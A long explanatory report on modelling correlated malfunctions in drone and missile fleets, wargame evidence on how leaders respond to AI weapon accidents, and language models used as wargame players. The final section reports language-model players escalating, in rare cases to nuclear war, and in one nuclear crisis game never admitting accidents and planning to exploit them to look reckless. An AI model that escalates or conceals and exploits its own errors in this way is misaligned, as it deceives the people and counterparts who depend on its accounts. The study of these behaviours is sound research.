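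To include reliability, the modeller replaces A with the number of platforms that work. Suppose 100 drones, each 90 percent reliable, fight 85 identical drones that never malfunction. On average 90 of the 100 work, and they win with about 30 left. If the failures are independent, the 100 win about 93 percent of the time. If all 100 fail together one time in ten and otherwise all work, they win 90 percent of the time. The chance of winning is similar, but defeats are much worse when the drones fail together, because the enemy keeps all 85 of its drones. In a typical defeat with independent failures, 84 of the 100 work and the enemy has 13 left.

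### Missile salvos

A warship can fire many missiles in one burst, so losses come in a few large steps. Hughes, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, described one exchange of salvos with two equations:

ΔA = (m_B × B − d_A × A) / s_A

ΔB = (m_A × A − d_B × B) / s_B

Here ΔA is the number of A's ships that B's salvo puts out of action. Each B ship fires m_B accurate missiles, each A ship can shoot down d_A of them, and it takes s_A hits to put one A ship out of action. The second equation gives B's losses in the same way. Losses can't be negative or exceed the size of the fleet.

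The subtraction creates a threshold. Defences stop every missile until they are saturated, and after that every accurate missile hits. If ten ships can each shoot down three missiles and one hit puts a ship out of action, a salvo of 30 does no damage and a salvo of 40 disables the whole fleet.

Hughes uses a battle between three aircraft carriers and two to show how much this differs from continuous fire. He estimates that in 1942 one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. If both sides attack at the same time, the larger side wins but loses two of its three carriers. Under continuous fire, it would lose only about three-quarters of one carrier. If the smaller side attacks first, the larger side is left with a single carrier. Any failure that delays one side's attack can therefore decide the battle.

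Reliability can enter the salvo equations through the number of ships taking part, the missiles they fire, or the missiles they shoot down. Hughes also adds multipliers between 0 and 1 for scouting, alertness and training. Fixing alertness at 0.9 makes the defence slightly weaker in every battle. Drawing it at random, with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0, gives the same average, but the whole defence fails at once whenever the draw is 0. *Stochastic Salvo Model* (Armstrong, 2004) adds random variation to the main inputs. Anyone using such a version should check whether the program draws that variation separately for each platform or once for the whole force.

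The naval historian Steven Wills writes in The MOC's *Time to Update the Salvo Equations* that the equations have become a standard method, but that their values for defence still rely on a 1994 study of missile attacks between 1967 and 1991. Few attacks since then have provided new data. The Israeli corvette *Hanit* in 2006 and the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in 2022 had defences but did not use them, while the American destroyers *Mason* and *Nitze* defeated an attack in 2016. An average over these ships would describe a defence that stops some of the missiles, which fits none of the ships. Wills cautions that much about these incidents is still unclear, but they are at least a reason to model the possibility that a ship's whole defence fails at once.

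Even with good data, the equations are better for comparing forces than for forecasting. Hughes describes a study by T. R. Beall in which simple equations reproduced past naval battles when Beall supplied facts from the battles, including hit rates, who fired when and who was surprised. Without those facts, no model, however detailed, could reproduce the battles.

### Why an average reliability misleads

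Suppose ten defenders face 30 incoming shots. Each defender can stop three, each shot that gets through destroys one defender, and each defender's interceptors have a 10 percent chance of failing. A calculation that uses the average reliability always gives 27 shots stopped and three defenders lost.

If the failures are independent and each one lets three shots through, the group loses nobody 35 percent of the time, three defenders 39 percent, six 19 percent, nine 6 percent and all ten 1.3 percent. The average loss is 2.97, so the average-reliability calculation gets the mean right but doesn't show the spread of losses.

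If all the interceptors fail together in 10 percent of attacks, the group loses everyone in those attacks and no one in the rest, an average of one defender per attack. Correlation has cut the average loss by two-thirds but made total loss about eight times as likely.

The average falls because most shots are wasted when everything fails at once. All 30 get through, but there are only ten defenders to destroy. When the failures are separate, nearly every shot that gets through destroys a defender.

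This depends on the size of the attack, as the table shows.

| Incoming shots | Lost, using average reliability | Independent failures: average lost | Independent failures: chance of losing all ten | Joint failure: average lost | Joint failure: chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.015% | 1 | 10% |
| 30 | 3 | 2.97 | 1.3% | 1 | 10% |
| 36 | 9 | 8.2 | 26% | 6.4 | 10% |

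Against 24 shots, the defenders have spare capacity, so two of them can fail without any loss. That spare capacity doesn't help when they all fail together, so correlation increases both the average loss and the chance of total loss. Against 36 shots, the defence is already overloaded, and separate failures often cause total loss. Correlation then reduces both the average loss and the chance of total loss, because when failures are correlated, every interceptor works in nine attacks out of ten.

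A modeller therefore can't adjust for correlation by raising or lowering the average loss. The program has to draw the failures first, calculate the battle's outcome for each draw and keep every result. A useful report would give the chances of losing nobody, of losing everybody and of having too few defenders left to do the job. An average of one loss is misleading here because, with joint failure, the group never loses exactly one.

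### Links within the equations

The salvo model also assumes that any defender can shoot down a missile aimed at any other. In practice, this requires a network that tells each defender which missiles the others are handling. If the network fails and each defender can protect only itself, an attacker can fire four shots at each of seven defenders in the force. Each of the seven stops three shots and is destroyed by the fourth. The attack destroys seven defenders with 28 shots, even though no interceptor malfunctions. If the network had been working, the defenders together would have stopped all 28 shots.

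Davis gives a similar example in *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models*, with ten targets, ten perfect interceptors and ten perfect missiles. If the defender assigns one interceptor to each target, an attacker can aim two missiles at each of five targets and be certain of destroying all five. The program therefore needs to track whether defenders can still share targets, as well as how many of them work. It also needs to track whether the attacker has noticed the failure, since an attacker who spread the 28 shots evenly would send no more than three at any defender and destroy none.

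### Dependent shots

Weapons analysts dealt with correlated failure long before anyone worried about drone software, mostly by studying shots that miss together. If n shots are independent and shot i has a chance qᵢ of missing, the chance of at least one hit is

P = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

*Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) separates two sources of error. Dispersion scatters each shot independently around the point of aim. Bias shifts every shot by the same amount, for instance because the sights are misaligned or the target's estimated position is wrong. When dispersion is small and bias is large, the shots land close together in the wrong place, and the formula no longer holds.

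In one of his examples, four weapons each destroy anything within 7.5 units of where they land. The bias has a standard deviation of 7.5 units in each direction, and the dispersion has a standard deviation of 1. A single shot has a 39 percent chance of destroying the target, so the independence formula gives four shots an 86 percent chance. If all four aim at the estimated position, the true chance is about 47 percent, because the second, third and fourth shots mostly land near where the first did.

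Washburn calculates that aiming the four shots at the corners of a square 11.7 units wide raises the chance to 80 percent without reducing the bias. Each shot is less likely to hit, but the shared bias is also less likely to make all four miss. The subject is established enough that the textbook *Combat Modeling* (Washburn and Kress, 2009) has separate chapters on shooting without feedback, shooting with feedback and target defence.

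Davis describes how American analysts met the same problem in the 1970s, when they estimated whether Soviet missiles could destroy 1,000 missile silos. Two warheads aimed at a silo were more likely to destroy it than one, but the main cause of failure was the missile carrying them, and when a missile failed, so did all its warheads. Davis uses a missile reliability of 0.85 and a 0.65 chance that a working warhead destroys its silo. If the two warheads come from different missiles, the chance of destroying the silo is 80 percent and about 200 silos survive. If both come from the same missile, the chance is 75 percent and about 254 survive.

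Analysts therefore often assumed that an attacker would "cross-target", sending warheads from different missiles to each silo. Similarly, when drones share a supplier or a software version, a planner can assign more than one kind of drone to each critical target. Cross-targeting doesn't help if every missile has the same fault. It also doesn't stop one warhead's explosion from disabling the next warhead. In Davis's calculation, this effect, when strong, more than doubled the number of surviving silos.

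Less obviously, the risks to ships crossing a minefield are also correlated, because the mines stay in place from one ship to the next. If the first ship finds a gap, the next can follow it. Davis reports that realistic minefield calculations often give distributions with several separate peaks, where a simple calculation that assumes independence would give one. He expects similar errors in virtually every part of combat modelling, because multiplying planning factors together assumes they are independent.

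### What published games assume

Analysts have published several wargames of a conflict over Taiwan, some of which rely heavily on large numbers of drones or missiles. Readers need to know how each game handled communication links and whether it allowed platforms to fail together.

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran 24 times. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, the allies won by destroying the Chinese amphibious fleet and any ports or airports that China had captured.

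A table of hit probabilities can represent either independent or joint failure, depending on how a game's umpires apply it. Suppose the table gives a missile a 70 percent chance of hitting, and a player fires 20. If the umpires roll dice for each missile, the salvo will nearly always score between 10 and 18 hits. If they roll once for the whole salvo, it will score 20 hits or none. If they apply the average, it will score 14 every time. Anyone reusing the CSIS results should therefore find out how the umpires decided which missiles hit.

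The small number of games also limits what they can show about joint failure. CSIS's *Lights Out?* adds 26 blockade games to the earlier 24, but a rare fleet-wide fault could easily not occur in any of the 50.

The RAND and US Air Force war games examined links more directly. In TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, RAND's David Ochmanek describes a simulated swarm of 1,000 drones over Taiwan and the strait. The drones look for targets, distract air defences from crewed aircraft and use up the enemy's missiles. They share data through a mesh network, in which each drone relays data for its neighbours. In a 2020 Air Force game, such a swarm played a key part in China's defeat, though later reporting called the victory pyrrhic.

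RAND studied eight classes of radio against different levels of jamming. Ochmanek says the study concluded that even very intensive jamming in the frequency bands used for 5G could not stop the drones from communicating if neighbouring drones stayed within 10 kilometres of each other. Some umpires in one Air Force war game were sceptical, and one asked who would command hundreds of drones. Ochmanek replied that software would do it, much as it directs Uber drivers in Manhattan.

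The radio analysis is a good answer to jamming, but it depends on the spacing between drones. If a shared fault disabled half the swarm and the rest spread out to cover the same area, the spacing would grow from 10 to about 14 kilometres, beyond the range that Ochmanek gave. The remaining drones could stay 10 kilometres apart only by covering half the area. If the fault were in the target-recognition software, the mesh could work perfectly and still carry the same mistake to every drone. The effect would also vary by task, since drones that can't recognise ships can't help find them but can still draw enemy missiles.

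The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, built poor communications into its game from the start. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports on the two-day exercise, held in November 2025 with long-range underwater drones. The drones had to stay submerged to avoid detection, so they mainly followed plans and programmed actions, and people recovered most of their data after the mission. The drones helped sink Chinese ships in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan, but the umpires ruled that in the Taiwan Strait China could destroy them faster than replacements arrived. The report concludes that the drones were useful but not decisive.

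That ruling implies a threshold. Suppose 20 drones enter the strait each day and each drone there has a 10 percent daily chance of being found and destroyed. The number of drones in the strait settles at about 200, when daily losses match arrivals. If China then finds a countermeasure that raises the chance to 50 percent, the number falls to 50 within four days and settles at about 40. Identical drones are likely to be vulnerable to the same countermeasure, so a modeller should let the loss rate change for all of them at once. Garlauskas lists several possible countermeasures, including fishing gear, nets and hunter-killer drones.

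Some choices in the game limit what it can show about joint failure. The leader of the American team writes that the players used the drones largely on their own, without the full benefits of cooperation with each other or with other forces. A breakdown in that cooperation would therefore have done less harm than it might in a real campaign. The leader also suggests that the umpires may have undervalued what the drones could do in large numbers, for example as a movable minefield. The game also did not cover how anyone would authorise individual autonomous attacks. Albacore, a company that develops underwater drones, paid for the work and gave technical advice, but took no part in writing the report. The finding that the drones would not be decisive is easier to trust because such a sponsor would hardly hope for it.

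### Quantity against quality

These games are part of a wider argument that AI favours large numbers of cheap weapons. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive if forces have a clear concept for using them. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines quantity versus quality as one of the four competitions, and recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

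ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes an example from the RAND analysis in which 950 cheaper, simpler drones defeat a force of better ones. It adds that they win "every time" under a mathematical model from the time of the First World War, presumably Lanchester's. The model's equations contain no randomness, so the same inputs always produce the same winner.

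Suppose the 950 drones face 300 that are each four times as effective. Under the square law, the 300 are as strong as 600 of the cheaper drones, so the 950 win with the equivalent of about 737 left. They would still win if 349 malfunctioned before the fight. If each drone independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, about 855 will work, and the number will almost certainly stay above 600, so the larger force is well protected against independent failures.

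In the table, the average failure rate is still 10 percent, but all the failures come from one shared fault. The cases differ in how many drones the fault disables and how often it occurs.

| Share of drones disabled | How often the fault strikes | Failure correlation ρ | Chance that the 950 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared fault | Never | 0 | Practically 100% |
| 30% | One battle in 3 | 0.22 | 100% |
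| 40% | One battle in 4 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 50% | One battle in 5 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 100% | One battle in 10 | 1 | 90% |

The chance of winning is lowest, at 75 percent, in the row where a fault disables 40 percent of the drones. Such a fault leaves 570, just too few to win, and it happens more often than one that disables them all. This row has neither the highest correlation nor the most severe fault, so a modeller who tested only ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 would miss it and see the chance of winning fall only to 90 percent. The result therefore depends on the choice of correlation model as well as the value of ρ.

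The square law also increases the damage from a shared fault. Because a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, a fault that disables half the drones removes three-quarters of that strength.

The smaller force is not necessarily the better purchase. Its 300 drones may share faults too, and in this example they lose to the full 950 even when all 300 work. The case for the larger force depends on how much its cheap drones have in common. Buying a thousand copies of one design is the cheapest way to build a large fleet, but it leaves the fleet most exposed to a single fault. Several independent designs would cost more per drone and fail together less often. RAND's recommendation of cyber resilience alongside mass matters here because a successful cyberattack on shared software is one of the few things that could disable 40 percent of a large fleet in an afternoon.

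## Representing how people respond to a malfunction

A model that calculates how many drones survive a shared fault should also represent the people who decide whether the fault leads to war. Leaders see an event, judge whether someone ordered it and choose a response, often while their own systems are failing. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), the Vox journalist Joshua Keating describes how the Soviet submarine B-59 came under attack from US depth charges during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The submarine could not contact Moscow or any other ship in the area, and its captain nearly fired a nuclear-armed torpedo. A model should be able to put its simulated leaders in the same position, having to interpret an attack without contact with anyone who could explain it.

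A game or simulation that includes a malfunction has to specify four things:

- Who knows that it was an accident. Operators may know at once while their own president still thinks an attack is under way, so the program should record each person's beliefs separately.
- How fast everyone else learns. An umpire who announces "a malfunction" at the start of a turn has set this time to zero.
- Whether the owner can stop its platforms. This depends on the command link and on lost-link behaviour.
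- Whether the owner can prove what happened. Software logs might convince the other side, but they would also reveal a weakness, and a government may refuse to share them.

The second setting often determines the outcome. Suppose engineers take six hours on average to trace a fault and are equally likely to succeed in any hour. The chance that they have an explanation in time is 28 percent if the other side chooses its response after two hours, and 86 percent if it waits twelve. Operators may also be slow to notice that anything is wrong. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, gives the example of an Eastern Airlines crew in 1972 who were so absorbed by a faulty indicator light that they missed the autopilot's slow descent into the Everglades.

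### Telling an accident from an order

Suppose 20 drones patrolling a border all fire across it at once. The country on the other side had put the chance of a deliberate attack that day at 1 percent, and it assumes all 20 would fire if ordered to. If it believes that drones misfire independently, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance that all 20 misfire is 0.001²⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. An order is then 10⁵⁸ times as likely as an accident, so the country's leaders see no reason to investigate.

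A second observer allows a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that makes every drone fire. For this observer,

chance of an order = P(order) / (P(order) + P(shared fault)) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50%

Correlated failure can look like the result of an order. How much it does depends on how correlated the observer believes the machines' failures to be, and that belief may be wrong. The program therefore needs one value of ρ for the actual correlation and a separate value for what each leader believes it to be.

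The even odds assume a high chance of the shared fault. If the second observer knows that each drone misfires on only one day in 1,000 on average, the chance of the shared fault can't be higher than 0.1 percent, and an order becomes ten times as likely as an accident. A crisis also makes an order more likely. If the chance of the shared fault is still 1 percent but the prior chance of a deliberate attack rises to 10 percent, an order is 91 percent likely. But a crisis also puts more drones in the air for longer, which gives a hidden fault more chances to appear, so the modeller should raise both probabilities.

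The drones' owner can also mistake a malfunction for a hostile act. If 24 boats go silent together and their commander thinks links fail independently, enemy jamming will seem the only explanation. One network outage could then convince each side that the other had acted first.

Later events can help an observer decide. The table starts from even odds and uses invented probabilities. Each row stands alone.

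| What the observer sees next | Chance of this after an order | Chance of this after a fault | Updated chance of an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other attacks follow | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| The owner says it was an accident | 50% | 95% | 34% |
| The owner recalls the drones at once | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| The drones keep coming | 95% | 20% | 83% |

Recalling drones reassures the other side more than a statement does, because an attacker can easily lie. But an owner who has lost control can't recall them, and they keep coming just as they would in a real attack. Lost-link behaviour therefore affects diplomacy as well as damage, because the owner's explanation is easier to believe if a drone stops when its link fails.

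The number of drones that fire is also evidence of whether they were ordered to fire or malfunctioned. Suppose an order would reach all 20 drones and each would then fire 98 percent of the time, while a fault would make each fire 70 percent of the time. Exactly 14 firing is about 100,000 times as likely under a fault as under an order. That inference fails if a commander might have ordered only 14 to fire, or if the observer can't count the drones that didn't fire.

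In the simplest rule for choosing a response, a leader retaliates when the probability that the attack was ordered exceeds W/(W + L), where W is the harm from retaliating against an accident and L is the harm from leaving a real attack unanswered. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If the leader thinks an unanswered attack would be four times as bad, perhaps because a second wave might follow, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Real leaders also get angry, worry about their reputations and argue with their advisers, so a modeller needs evidence about how people choose.

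### A game with a scripted misfire

The most detailed evidence on how people respond to an AI weapon's accident comes from a game at Stanford University. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on 214 national security experts who played it in 48 teams. The game's sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*).

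Each team advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan, where small Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group. The group had a new AI system that linked its ships' defences and could fire with or without human approval. The designers randomly varied what they told teams about the system's accuracy at assessing threats in tests (70 to 85 percent or 95 to 99 percent) and about the crew (only basic training or well trained). Teams then recommended rules for using the system.

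In the second move's scenario, the president had used the system regardless of the team's recommendation, and a destroyer had fired on the militia boats, causing significant Chinese casualties. The designers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended, then randomly assigned one of two Chinese reactions. In one, Beijing called for calm and withdrew its boats, but also announced exercises. In the other, Beijing claimed the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and moved to control the airspace.

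China's posture changed what the human teams chose. The system's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect, but with 48 teams the study was likely to detect only a large one. A modeller can infer that the victim's behaviour after an accident matters a good deal to the side that caused it. The result doesn't show which part of that behaviour mattered, because each version of China's posture combined several signals.

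Teams were also fairly consistent. Those that chose aggressive actions before the misfire had a 94 percent chance of doing so again afterwards, compared with 65 percent for teams that had chosen de-escalatory ones. These are not probabilities of retaliation. Lamparth and colleagues counted defending, deterring and even gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, and call their classification subjective. The consistency is still useful for a simulation, which should draw a leader's temperament once per run and keep it. A program that draws each decision independently makes the same mistake as one that draws each drone's failure independently. (Language models also played this game, and differed from the human teams on about a quarter to more than half of the available actions.)

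In autumn 2025, Keating took part in a version that put the players on the Chinese side. His group activated a similar system, which had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests, but required a human order before it could fire. The system still malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing US service members. All the groups kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

The script included the accident regardless of what players chose, so neither version can show whether caution prevents accidents. The scripts do create a hard problem of proof, because a government that says its weapon needed human approval, and then says that no human approved the shot, has to convince its opponent of both claims.

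### Blame and retaliation

In the Stanford game, players dealt with an accident caused by their own weapon. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked US national security experts about a rival's weapon killing American troops by accident. The experts considered retaliation more deserved when the weapon used AI than when the accident involved only human operators.

This matters for the inference example because the experts knew the event was an accident. Proof that nobody ordered an attack may therefore not be enough to prevent retaliation, possibly because people hold a government responsible for deploying a machine it could not control. A model in which retaliation depends only on the probability that someone ordered the attack omits this effect, so it needs a separate parameter for blame.

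Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. In the same crisis, an AI warning system might therefore make leaders hesitate, while an AI weapon that kills their soldiers might make them less forgiving.

Survey research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly addressed other questions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) examines public support for military AI in nine countries. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* examines whether support varies with factors such as the risk of misidentifying a target. The study closest to the question of blame is *Is Morality a Convenience?*, an April 2026 conference paper on how a sense of threat shapes Americans' views of moral responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled warfare. Judging responsibility for civilian deaths differs from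 deciding whether to retaliate against a rival, so the 2022 experiment remains the better guide to decisions about retaliation.

Public opinion can still enter the model through its effect on leaders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which used a sample of 800 UK citizens to study automated nuclear threats, cites an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. A simulated leader who privately believes a malfunction was an accident might therefore still retaliate if televised casualties led the public to favour force.

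### Losing a drone

The main evidence that uncrewed platforms calm a crisis comes from Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*. He gave different groups of national security professionals the same scenario, in which an adversary shot down a US military aircraft, and varied only whether the aircraft had a crew. The groups responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone, and a survey experiment on military officers supported the result.

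Lin-Greenberg gives a forward-looking reason and an emotional reason for restraint after the loss of a drone. Compared with losing a crewed aircraft, losing a drone gives leaders less reason to weaken the rival's forces or defend their own reputation, and it causes less anger and less desire for revenge. In his example from 2015, Russia publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone in October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

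The finding concerns a hostile act, so it only partly applies to malfunctions. It suggests that people will react mildly when a broken drone falls into the sea or an opponent captures it, but it provides little evidence of how they will react when a malfunctioning drone kills someone.

The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues the opposite, that uncrewed systems encourage leaders to take risks they would avoid with people on board. Both sides cite Iran's destruction of an American surveillance drone in 2019. Lin-Greenberg quotes President Trump's remark that "We had nobody in the drone". The Forge emphasises that Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, cancelled it less than an hour beforehand, and then launched cyberattacks against Iranian radars and missile batteries. Both accounts fit this response, which was milder than it might have been but still spread the conflict into cyberspace.

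Another of The Forge's cases shows that it matters which side is reacting. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria, and Israel shot it down. Israel then attacked the drone's base, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and other military positions near Damascus. Israel, the country the drone had entered, began the escalation, whereas Lin-Greenberg studied how the country that loses a drone reacts. His result would be consistent with a mild Iranian reaction but bears little on Israel's.

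### Machine speed and unknown algorithms

RAND's 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* included a wargame in which both people and machines made decisions. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A leader's willingness to treat an event as an accident makes no difference if machines have already responded to it. A model should therefore include the actions that each side's systems take before its leaders can judge the event.

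RAND's players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. Keating describes a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz that explains the appeal. In it, President Kennedy programs ships in 1962 to fire on any Soviet vessel that tries to run the blockade of Cuba. If the Soviets believed him, they would find the threat hard to dismiss, much as a driver can win a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But Kennedy would have to trust the machines not to make a mistake.

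Using autonomy as a signal makes it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If a government raises its drones' autonomy to look determined and a fault then makes them fire, the other side has good reason to think the government meant them to fire. The other side may also miss the signal, since it can't see a software setting unless someone announces it. The program should record both the setting and what the opponent believes it to be. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate.

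RAND's players also seemed to interpret crewed and uncrewed forces differently. The study suggests that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, though allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a sign of weaker commitment. These ideas come from one exploratory game, so they are better treated as possibilities to test than as settings for a model.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played two tabletop exercises about a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. The designers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other did not know what they were. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which followed a script the players did not know about.

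In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures. Players who did not know the rival's capabilities made more diplomatic contact, partly to learn what those capabilities were. Both groups worried that the rival's automated warning systems might misclassify extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack.

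CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but the experiment can't support so strong a claim. For an option that about half of the 29 players favoured, the two roughly equal groups would have had to differ by about 36 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. The experiment also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. The rival's attacks were all deliberate, so players never had to decide whether a machine had made a mistake. CSIS itself expects gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

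### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from who was hurt. The drone in Lin-Greenberg's study had no crew, while the accident in his survey with Horowitz killed American troops. The two results are compatible if leaders care little about losing a machine but a great deal about a machine killing their people. A simulation should therefore record deaths separately from platforms lost, and let both affect the response.

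The two games also differed in timing. People who discuss a response can slow a crisis down, and CSIS's players looked for ways to do so. They lose that option when the systems respond first, as happened in RAND's game. A model can include both findings by having machines respond in the first few minutes and people in the hours that follow.

The studies also measure different things, since Lin-Greenberg looks at how people respond to one incident, while The Forge's argument is partly about how often incidents happen. Suppose crewed patrols lead to one shootdown a year, with a 20 percent chance of escalation, and cheaper drone patrols lead to five, with a 5 percent chance each. The yearly chance of at least one escalation is then 20 percent with crews and 23 percent with drones, even though each drone incident is much less likely to escalate.

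Finally, the victim of an accident has to work out whether the attack was ordered, which the weapon's owner may already know. The Stanford designers told every team that the weapon had misfired, so no team had to make that judgment. In 1988, after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, the US government insisted that it was an accident. Iranian leaders called it deliberate, as The Forge recounts, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. A game can't produce that reaction if it tells both sides that the attack was an accident.

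### No test of joint failure

None of these studies tested how leaders respond when many platforms malfunction together. Lin-Greenberg's scenario involved one aircraft. CSIS's third round included simultaneous losses of satellites, radars and airfields, but enemy strikes caused them. RAND attributes the escalation in its game to speed. The Stanford game came closest. Its AI system linked the defences of a whole carrier group, so a shared fault could plausibly have made several ships fire, but only one destroyer fired in the script.

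So the inference example has not been tested on people. Its central prediction is that people will forgive one stray drone more readily than twenty, even when the same software error explains both. Some players might instead forgive the twenty more readily, because they doubt that any government would order such a strange attack.

A game could test this by varying the number of drones that fire and keeping the number of deaths the same. Players should represent the side that was fired on and have to work out the cause themselves. If 30 percent of teams retaliated when one drone fired and 50 percent when twenty did, designers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total of 186 is almost four times as many teams as the Stanford game had. A survey experiment could reach that sample size more cheaply, but it would leave out the arguments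 between players.

Until someone runs such a test, a modeller can simulate two kinds of leader, one who assumes malfunctions are independent and one who allows for a shared fault. Running every scenario with each kind, and with the two facing each other, would show how much the results depend on that assumption. If war follows only when leaders assume independence, briefing them on shared faults before a crisis might prevent more harm than making the drones slightly more reliable.

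## Using language models as players and umpires

Testing how leaders respond when many platforms malfunction together would take almost 200 teams of human players. A language-model player (a large language model that chooses moves in a wargame in place of a person) can play that many games, but the modeller has to find out how much its choices reflect the crisis rather than the way the game is set up.

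### How a turn works

A controlling program runs the game and calls on a language model whenever a player has to decide. A typical turn has five steps.

1. The program sends a role prompt, which describes the leader the model is playing and sometimes sets an objective.
2. It adds the state of the world, such as the forces left, the territory held and recent moves.
3. The model replies with a move, which it picks from a menu or describes in its own words.
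4. An umpire decides what the move achieves. The umpire can be a formula, a person or another language model.
5. The program updates the state of the world and starts the next turn.

The model usually has only the information about earlier turns that the program includes in its prompt. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a nuclear crisis game in which each player receives a record of its opponent's last five moves, and the worst betrayals stay in that record for longer. The designer therefore decides how much of the game's history a player can use. If the prompt omits that a drone fleet went silent two turns ago, the player will act as though it never happened.

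The main attraction of language models is scale. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), written by a wargaming practitioner, points out that a scenario can now run thousands of times, with different starting conditions and enemy moves, before people play it. The designer can also change one detail, such as whether one drone misfires or twenty do, and hold everything else constant. A model can play each version without remembering the others, which people can't do.

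### Early experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented nations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that all five models tested escalated in some form, even from a neutral start. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The sudden escalations followed no reliable pattern.

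Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts by having the models play the Stanford game about a misfiring AI weapon. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario. Payne adds that the models failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents, which limits their use for simulating leaders with different temperaments.

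Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

### A nuclear crisis with accidents

Payne's game is the most useful of these experiments for modelling malfunctions because it includes them. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

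Both sides moved at the same time. Each model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. A formula gave territory to whichever side had escalated further, and a lead of five points won the game.

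Once a side's action reached the nuclear part of the ladder, which begins with signalling at 125, an accident could happen, in which the program replaced the chosen action with one at one to three rungs higher. The affected side learned that the change was unintended, but its opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 percent), on 46 turns in total.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, scored at 950, and the accident moved it up the one remaining rung. In the other it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, scored at 725, and the accident moved it up three rungs. That campaign meant several tactical nuclear strikes, but not an attack on the enemy's cities. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, and it did so once.

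Accidents are easy to mistake for deception in the records of such a game. In its last move of the second game, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but the accident rule raised the executed action to 1,000. Yet the paper presents this move as the end of a long deception. A program should store the chosen and executed actions separately so that analysts can tell accidents from lies.

In Payne's game, a side that has an accident knows at once and has full control again on the next turn. Its opponent gets no notice of the accident from the program. The side that had the accident can admit it in a public statement but cannot prove it.

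No model ever admitted an accident, although the program prompted the models to consider doing so. The experiment therefore can't show whether an opponent would have believed an admission. Some models planned to exploit the accident instead of admitting it. Gemini, for example, predicted that its opponent would think it more reckless than it was. A reputation for recklessness may be useful in a game that gives territory to the side that escalates further.

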